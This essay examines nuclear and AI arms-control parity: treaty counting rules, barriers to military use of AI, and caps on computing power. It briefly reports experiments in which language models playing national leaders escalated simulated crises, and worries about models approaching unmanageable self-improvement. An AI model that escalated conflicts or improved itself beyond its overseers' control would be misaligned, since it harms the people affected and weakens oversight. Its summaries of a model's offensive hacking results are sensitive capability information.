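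The Budget Office forecast that adding 250 Backfire bombers would raise the Soviet total for 1985 by 10 percent in launchers, but only 6 percent in warheads and 2 percent in equivalent megatonnage. The dispute over the Backfire therefore mattered most under a treaty that counted launchers.

The SALT II negotiators never agreed on whether the Soviet Backfire bomber was a strategic weapon. The treaty left it out, and Brezhnev instead promised separately not to give it intercontinental range, including by refueling it in the air, and to build no more than 30 a year.

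Some aircraft shared a basic design with a heavy bomber but were used for other work, such as refueling or reconnaissance. SALT II excluded them from its count of heavy bombers only if they had "functionally related observable differences", physical features that showed they could not do a bomber's job, such as the absence of bomb bay doors. Different paint would not have qualified, because it doesn't affect what an aircraft can carry. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 tankers based on a heavy bomber such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

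The United States also had to make its cruise-missile carriers recognizable. It added a curved fairing where the wing of the B-52G met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could tell these aircraft from other B-52s. The fairing did not carry the missiles, and it worked as a marker because the United States wanted the Soviet Union to be able to identify the carriers.

New START let a country remove a bomber from the count by converting it to conventional use. The United States did this with its B-1B bombers by removing nuclear wiring connectors and welding a sleeve into the mountings for cruise missiles. It also converted some B-52s and submarine launch tubes, but Russia complained that it could not confirm those changes were irreversible. Inspectors could see the alterations, but the two sides disputed how quickly the United States could undo them, which is a question of breakout.

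### Does parity matter if both sides can retaliate?

In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. A country that can inflict that much damage on its opponent even after a surprise attack on its own forces has what strategists call secure retaliation.

Suppose that 300 surviving warheads would do this much damage. A country that expects to keep 2,000 after the worst attack gains little from another 500, and its rival gains little from having 500 more than that country. On this view, the parties can accept crude counting rules and small inequalities because neither could use them to win a war. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, expressed the idea in 1974 when he asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He later said he regretted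 the remark.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who had helped negotiate SALT I, disagreed. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, he argued that the balance after an exchange of attacks on nuclear forces mattered most, and that Soviet throw-weight was shifting it in Moscow's favor. If a Soviet attack destroyed most American ICBMs but spared the cities, the president could give way, or could strike Soviet cities knowing that the Soviet reserve would destroy American ones. Because leaders on both sides could foresee this choice, Nitze thought the stronger side would be bolder in a crisis before anyone fired a missile. He had earlier compared nuclear weapons to queens in chess, which influence what the other pieces can do even when they do not move.

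Jan Lodal, who had worked on nuclear policy at the White House, replied in the same journal that April, arguing that American forces were adequate. The Budget Office's report sets out the main objections to scenarios like Nitze's. An attack on silos would kill millions of Americans, so Soviet leaders could not count on a restrained response. The president could also use thousands of surviving weapons against military bases or isolated economic targets instead of destroying cities. And if the United States built weapons to destroy the remaining Soviet silos after an attack, Moscow might see them as weapons for a first strike and be tempted to shoot first in a crisis.

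Nitze's scenario is weak as a prediction of war. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on an attack whose results their own planners could not forecast, and guess correctly how an American president would react. The argument about perceptions is harder to dismiss, because allies, rivals and senators may act on a visible inequality even if it would make no difference in a war, as with the Jackson amendment. But perceptions also depend on which measure officials publicize. In 1976, the United States would have looked far behind if officials quoted missile throw-weight and far ahead if they quoted warheads.

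Later research has not settled whether numerical superiority helps in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to prevail in nuclear crises. In the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that coercive threats by nuclear states had not succeeded more often than those by other states. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, and there have been few nuclear crises to study. Researchers still use the old measures to study this. A dataset by Kyungwon Suh, republished by Our World in Data (2025), gives each nuclear state's warheads, equivalent megatonnage and lethality against hard targets from 1945 to 2010.

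Secure retaliation is also not guaranteed to last. If sensors or AI made submarines much easier to find, the number of surviving warheads could fall sharply even if the number counted by a treaty stayed the same. The case for tolerating small differences between arsenals therefore depends on both sides keeping a wide margin of surviving warheads.

### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty has replaced it, leaving the United States and Russia without agreed limits on their strategic nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 but had said it would keep to the numerical limits.

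Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year and that President Donald Trump did not formally reply. Experts told Reuters that within a couple of years each side could deploy hundreds more warheads than the treaty allowed. The two governments also lost information they had gained under the treaty by exchanging more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), and by inspecting each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

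Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months ended in August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the two sides were not discussing a replacement.

Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which makes parity harder to define. Reuters puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at around 4,000 each. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal. A ceiling based on existing forces would keep China in third place, much as the 5:5:3 naval ratio did to Japan. American planners worry that under equal ceilings, Russia and China together would have twice as many warheads as the United States. Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) criticized the Biden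 administration for saying it would not maintain parity with both countries.

China holds that the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, should cut first. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear arms together in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Kang calls these the first leader-level talks on the subject since New START expired (*Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*). The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

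## Why is it hard to convert AI capability into military advantage?

A country with the best AI models can fail at any of the steps needed to use them in war. Its military has to get access to the models, find the computing power to run them, supply them with current data and connect them to sensors and weapons. Officers then have to reorganize their work around the models and decide how far to trust them.

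### Access and computing power

Private companies own the leading American models, so the armed forces have to negotiate to use them. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk because it would not allow the models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, a month after a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel one under a different law. The Pentagon could not remove Claude immediately. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that Claude was then the only custom AI platform deeply integrated into classified American defense networks, and that the Pentagon planned a six-month transition to OpenAI's systems.

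American agencies also had uneven access to Anthropic's next model. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, to about 40 organizations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, was using the model despite the blacklisting, and that the NSA's British counterparts had access through their government's AI Security Institute. Two days later Axios reported that the agency that helps American banks and power plants defend against hackers did not have it.

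U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking, plans to build systems that can switch between AI models so that it doesn't depend on any one supplier, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command's chief AI officer said operators might even want to use an open-source Chinese model. A list of the models each country's companies have trained would therefore be a poor guide to what that country's armed forces can use.

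A military with access to a model still has to run it, and more computing power usually produces better results. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it used up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt at a simulated attack, the most the testers allowed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, with a thousand runs of the model for less than $20,000. With the same model at that price, a state with $20 million could search a thousand programs of similar size, while a state with $200,000 could search only ten.

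The computing power also has to be in the right place. A large data center cannot help a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Ferguson (2026) points out in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that chips are now cheap enough to put AI in every drone, which makes jamming less effective. An agreement that counted all computing operations alike would add together those of data centers and drone chips, even though they do different jobs.

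### Data and weapons

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how much AI can add and what it depends on. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines information from many sources and helps officers choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about that many targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) warns that one published description of Claude's role appears to be wrong.

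On the same day, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016, so some of the American targeting data was about ten years out of date. An American analyst flagged the change in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder, nobody saw the note, and the military's systems did not share information with one another. The Pentagon had the information it needed to avoid the strike, and a better model would not have helped without the note.

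It is also unclear what limits the pace of strikes when a military can find targets quickly. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's rate. The count does not show whether targets, weapons or orders limited the pace after the first day.

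Suppose Northland's software proposes 1,000 targets a day, its staff can check 400 and its forces can hit 300. If Northland doubles the output of its software, it still hits 300. If it instead buys enough missiles to hit another 100 a day, it hits 400. To hit more than 400, it would also need more staff. A rival that measured only Northland's software would overestimate the effect of the software upgrade and miss the effect of the new missiles.

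According to Ferguson, the United States lags most in weapons. Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers may build between 8 and 15 million. An American plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. The comparison is rough, because Ferguson is arguing for a large American buildup and the Chinese figure seems to include civilian drones. But the gap is large enough that the United States could have much better software than China and still have far fewer drones to run it on. China has fought no war since 1979 and lacks the combat data that Ukraine uses to train its systems.

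### Organization and trust

Militaries have taken a long time to absorb broadly useful technologies in the past. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats electricity as the closest precedent for AI. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they saved little energy. Most of the gain came after they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces likewise took decades to put electricity to use in radios, searchlights, submarines and gun-aiming systems.

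Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military needs a strong civilian industry to draw on. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia had too few electrical engineers and firms to keep up with Britain in other uses of electricity. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity output per person until 1930. This suggests looking at engineers, suppliers and infrastructure as well as inventions, although one historical case cannot show how long militaries will take to adopt AI, and software spreads faster than power stations.

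Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on new technology at the Pentagon, argues in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that being first will bring little lasting advantage in most uses of AI because so many countries and companies are working on it. Ding and Dafoe respond to this line of argument by saying that countries that fall behind do not inevitably catch up. The two views are partly about different things, since a model can spread quickly while the ability to use it well does not.

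The sources agree that a country can invent an AI capability and still be slow to adopt it. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would lead in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting held the government back, and that China might make the breakthroughs later but adopt them faster. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) described decisions about how to organize around AI as still at an early stage. Eight years later, Cyber Command had its first dedicated budget for AI. According to Ferguson, Ukraine has moved much faster because its drone makers work directly with front-line units and update their products within weeks.

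Operators also have to trust a system enough to use it, but not so much that they act on its mistakes. In the spring of 2026, during the campaign against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks (2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. An officer who knows this may check every recommendation by hand and lose much of the speed that the software offered.

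### What a count of models would leave out

If negotiators tried to count models anyway, they would first have to decide which ones were military. The same model can help a company repair its own software and help an army break into someone else's. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe describe civilian and military AI as deeply integrated and often functionally identical. The League of Nations' drafters faced a similar problem with war potential, but they could at least look for physical signs of military use, such as gun mountings on a liner.

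Another difficulty is that copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a second tank costs about as much as the first, so the number of copies doesn't measure military strength. Models also spread beyond their owners. Lamberth and Scharre note that open-source equivalents of two prominent OpenAI models appeared within 14 and 15 months, and that someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum. If Southland steals Northland's best model, a count of models would show them as equal, even though Northland might have ten times as many chips to run it on.

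The same model is also more useful for some military tasks than for others. In cyber operations, its output can be the attack itself, so few steps separate a better model from a better result. In intelligence work, it can sort reports faster, but the conclusions will be wrong if the reports are. A model that advises commanders is of little use if they ignore it. An attack drone may need only a small program that recognizes vehicles, in which case having the world's best general-purpose model would not improve it. In weapons research, the benefit arrives only when factories build the new designs, which may take years. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) looks beyond force and deterrence to the resources behind national power and to how well governments understand a changing situation. A country could gain a great deal in both without fielding new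 weapons.

Finally, a model may have abilities that nobody has found yet. A month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that its best released model was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from explicit training. An agreement that rated models by their known military uses in March 2026 would have been out of date in April.

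### The jump in software exploitation

Mythos Preview is a good test of what a measured gain in capability means for a state because many organizations have examined it. To break into a system, an attacker usually first finds a vulnerability, or flaw in the software, and then develops an exploit, a way of using that flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own program.

Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript code, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws in the next version, so the exploits would work only against people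 who had not updated. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them measuring exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some commentators had rated the two models about equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic supplied to its partners.

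The evidence on discovering flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations reported 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than in 2025, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may reflect how much they searched. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

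The AI Security Institute tested whether models could carry out a whole attack, a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Military networks are presumably better defended than most, although probably not all of them are.

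A model seven months ahead of the trend does not give the United States a seven-month military lead over China. The trend describes published models, and Epoch AI did not compare governments. Anthropic, which owns the model, was in court with the Pentagon, and most of the organizations with access to Mythos were using it to find holes in their own systems. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA had begun to explore using it for attacks, but it is unclear whether anyone has used it in a live operation.

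It is uncertain even whether AI capability increases or reduces a state's military advantage. When Mythos Preview helps a company repair a flaw, the repair protects the company's American and Chinese users who install the update. It may also close a route that American spies had been using. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favor defenders in the long run but think attackers could benefit first. The tests are strong evidence that a state with access to the model could develop more exploits, faster, for the same money. To gain a military advantage from those exploits, the state would need targets that its rival had not patched, a way to reach them, and a use for that access at the right moment in a crisis.

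### Whether a lead compounds

A small lead in AI might grow, because developers can use AI to do AI research. In June 2026, according to Ferguson, Anthropic expressed concern that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. If better models speed up work on their successors, the leading state advances faster, and two rivals who accept near-equality today could be far apart in two years.

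In a simple model of how this might work, a country's level is its progress, measured in months of research at today's pace. Northland's level is 6 higher than Southland's. A country's research runs twice as fast once it reaches level 6, and four times as fast once it reaches level 18.

| Months from now | Northland's level | Southland's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
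| 12 | 42 | 18 | 24 |

The gap in capability doubles every six months, but Southland always stays six months behind Northland, because the model assumes that each country's rate of progress depends only on its own level. The gap grows because Northland makes more progress in each six months than in the previous six. Whether the gap matters in a war depends on whether Northland can do something decisive before Southland reaches the same level.

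Slow adoption makes it harder to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. If Northland leads in AI but its armed forces need two years to make use of a new model, Southland's models will have surpassed it long before they finish. AI might shorten those two years by designing weapons or writing software for them, but it is less likely to speed up building factories or training crews. However, Southland may be unable to catch up if it has fewer chips, or if Northland uses its lead to sabotage Southland's research. Southland could also close the gap overnight through theft.

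Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI could achieve. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a country with a huge lead could not safely invade a rival with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. It would have to find and destroy nearly the whole arsenal at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions, while the rival could use decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly accepted the compounding argument might start a war to stop its rival's lead from becoming decisive.

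### Two states, two weights

To turn all this into a balance, negotiators would have to say how much each ingredient is worth. Suppose Northland has 3 units of computing power and 1 of drones, while Southland has 1 of computing power and 3 of drones. Give computing power a weight of 0.6 and drones 0.4. Northland scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2 and Southland scores 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8. Swapping the weights reverses the order:

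| Weight on computing power | Weight on drones | Northland | Southland | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Northland |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | Southland |

The U.S. Army's weighted scores for tanks and artillery had the same weakness, but the Army could at least draw on decades of experience with both.

Adding the two scores also assumes that one ingredient can replace the other. Ding and Dafoe point out that general-purpose technologies gain much of their value in combination with others, and multiplying the scores would reflect that better. Each state then scores 3 × 1 = 3. If Northland adds a unit of drones, its score rises to 3 × 2 = 6, while another unit of computing power would raise it only to 4 × 1 = 4. A freeze on drones would therefore hurt Northland more than a freeze on computing power under this formula, but less under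 the additive formula with its original weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Northland's negotiators would need to know which formula is more accurate before they could tell which limit to resist.

Other countries' wars offer some evidence on the weights. Ferguson reports that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which suggests a high weight on drones in a land war with a fairly static front. The figure is much weaker evidence for how to weight drones in a war at sea in the western Pacific, where distances are greater and the targets are ships.

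Exercises could be designed to fit the particular war being considered. A military could run the same exercise three times, once at full strength, once with half its computing power and once with half its drones, and compare how much each loss hurt its performance. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the U.S. Air Force, has argued that simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, so some of the tools needed may exist anyway. But sharing the results would show a rival which loss hurt most, and a military that did share them would have reason to stage the exercise so that its own forces looked weak.

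Budgets show what a government thinks is worth buying, but the League of Nations' experts could not use them to compare countries' armaments. If Ferguson is right that the Pentagon buys the wrong things, its budget is also a poor guide to what wins wars.

Two states could agree on who is ahead without evidence that settles the exact weights. In the additive example, Northland is ahead whenever computing power has a weight above 0.5. If every exercise gave a weight between 0.55 and 0.7, the states could agree that Northland was ahead without agreeing on the margin. Real forces, however, would have dozens of ingredients instead of two. According to War on the Rocks, uncertainty about AI's military value is likely to make great powers reluctant to accept any limits on it.

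### Singling out particular uses

Lamberth and Scharre think a narrower approach could work. Governments never tried to limit industrialization as a whole, but between 1868 and 1936 they wrote rules for some of its products, such as submarines, aircraft and poison gas. Some of those rules failed in war, for instance because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship became an easy target. The failures were not caused by difficulty in defining the weapons. Negotiators might likewise leave general-purpose AI alone and assess a few military applications one by one.

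This works best when the application is a distinct object. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all such drones, whether or not AI controls them, because an inspector can see a drone's size and payload but not its software. Analysts could also use the fighting in Ukraine to estimate these drones' military value. A ban would not need weights. A ratio would be harder, because a country that builds millions of civilian drones a year could arm many of them quickly, and the parties would again be arguing about war potential.

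Testers can measure exploit development better than almost any other military use of AI, as the work on Mythos Preview shows, but a state that gave it up would also lose a tool for finding and repairing flaws in its own systems.

Targeting software such as Maven is a clearly military use of AI, and its owner can assess it by comparing how many targets officers process with and without it. A rival cannot make that comparison. The rival would see the same aircraft and missiles as before and would have to guess, before a war, how many strikes a day they could carry out.

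## Could an agreement count computing power?

A government may be able to see the computers that run a rival's military software, even though it can't see how good the software is. Computing power is the closest thing in AI to the warship tonnage of the 1920s. AI chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia supplies more than 60 percent of total AI computing power. The biggest data centers use as much electricity as a city and need cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph.

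*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a state could cheat without building anything conspicuous.

Computing power is also linked to what AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it, with algorithms and data, as one of three inputs that drive progress. The computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

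### Three things to count

Negotiators could limit the operations used in one training run, the stock of chips in a country, or the total capacity of its data centers.

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens of training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

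An inspector who doesn't know N and D can estimate the same figure from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a standard, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. If 20,000 of them run at 40 percent of that speed for 87 days, or 7.5 million seconds, they perform

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,500,000 = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Analysts measure a stock of chips by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and adding up the results, which gives a total in H100-equivalents. Suppose Northland has one million chips that are twice as fast as an H100, and Southland has two million that are half as fast. Southland has more chips, but Northland has two million H100-equivalents to Southland's one million. Similarly, China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10 percent of their total computing power, according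 to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that summarizes data from Epoch AI.

A chip's peak speed doesn't account for its memory or its links to other chips, which matter greatly for running large models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted only operations per second would have missed this difference. It would also give engineers a reason to improve whatever the count left out, as naval architects did under the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers.

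Data-center capacity is usually expressed as electric power, which is easier to observe from outside than the chips are but harder to convert into computing capacity. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock needed more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives OpenAI 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. Part of the gap may be cooling and other equipment that only one of the figures includes. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a cap on gigawatts would allow more computing each time a country replaced its chips.

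### Who has the computing power

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, but nobody knows the exact ratio. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Banyan Hill's summary, the American share of new computing power rose from 60–63 percent a year in 2022–2024 to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only large clusters, estimated the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

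China's share of the world's AI computing power depends partly on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of it at the end of 2025. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of the computing power available to China in November 2026, and at a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. An agreement would need a rule for counting an American chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

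Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If the highest figure is right, most of China's AI computing power was smuggled in.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every known source and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number worked backward from what Chinese companies and agencies use AI for, and also got 2.8 million. The match offers only limited reassurance because the second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. By the same arithmetic, that range gives a total of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

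Hughes froze existing stocks of warships in 1922, and Japan resented the resulting 5:3 ratio. A similar freeze on computing power would be much harder for the weaker side to accept. Shares of 72 and 10 percent would give a ratio of about 5:0.7. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1, which would make the ratio 5:0.3.

But a 5:3 ratio would require a huge change. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. If the United States kept everything, China could grow to 8.6 million, more than four times what it has. Its own factories could not fill that allowance soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If China's stock stayed the same instead, the United States would have to scrap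 more than three-quarters of its own, leaving 3.3 million.

### Thresholds that governments have set or considered

Existing rules set thresholds for individual training runs or data centers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither rule banned training runs above its threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

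These numbers date quickly. By June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

In November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department set a threshold for chips instead of training runs. Suppliers now need a license to ship chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule exempts chips that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption could become a large loophole, since a major customer in Johor, Malaysia, is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. NATO and the Soviet Union disputed a similar exemption for tanks assigned to coastal defense.

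A limit on the size of each training run doesn't maintain a balance between two countries, even if both comply. Northland might carry out twenty runs just below the limit while Southland has the resources for only one. To preserve a ratio, the parties would have to cap each country's total number of chips or operations. The Washington treaty similarly limited both the size of each battleship and each navy's total tonnage.

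### A 5:3 cap and better algorithms

Suppose Northland and Southland agree to a 5:3 cap on chips. Northland keeps 5 million H100-equivalents and Southland 3 million. Southland's researchers then find a way to train a model of the same quality with half as many operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method as the number of operations the old method needs for a given level of performance, divided by the number the new one needs. Southland's gain is 2. Multiplying each side's chips by its gain gives its effective computing power:

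Northland: 5 × 1 = 5

Southland: 3 × 2 = 6

The effective ratio is now 5:6 instead of 5:3, so Southland, which accepted the smaller share, is ahead. Inspectors counting chips would still correctly report that both sides were complying. Restoring an effective 5:3 ratio would require Southland to cut its stock to 1.5 million chips, which gives it a strong incentive to keep the discovery secret. If Northland had found the method instead, the effective ratio would be 10:3.

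The likelihood of such a reversal depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a gain of about 2.1-fold a year, while an earlier study of the same period found 2.8-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated between four- and eightfold a year from two generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked which model had reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far.

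Some of the measured gain comes from better training data, and some may come from developers tuning their models to the tests. Few companies publish their training compute, so researchers often have to fit a trend to a handful of models.

The table assumes the gains continue at a steady rate under the cap. The last column shows how far ahead Southland's algorithms would have to be to cancel Northland's 5:3 advantage. This lead is the time algorithms take to improve by a factor of 5/3.

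| Gain per year | Effective size of a capped training run after three years | Time until a run a tenth of that size does as well as the original | Lead in algorithms that cancels 5:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 9 times the original | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 2.1 years | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 1 year | 3 months |
| 60-fold | 216,000 times | 7 months | 6 weeks |

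If both sides' algorithms improve at the same pace, the ratio between the two sides stays the same, although each can do far more than when it signed. But even at the slowest rate in the table, any fixed limit on what a single training run can produce becomes largely obsolete within a few years, whereas the Washington treaty's limits lasted almost fifteen years.

### Computing power spent after the main training run

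The formula 6 × N × D covers the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

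*METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the early capability gains from reinforcement learning, in 2024 and 2025, took only a fraction of total training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. Developers also began to let models run for longer at about the same time, so the data don't show how much each change contributed.

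A cap on training runs would therefore have to cover reinforcement learning. This is awkward because much of the computation consists of the model answering questions, which it also does for paying customers. A developer could also improve a finished model in several rounds, each below the limit, unless the treaty counted every operation in the model's history.

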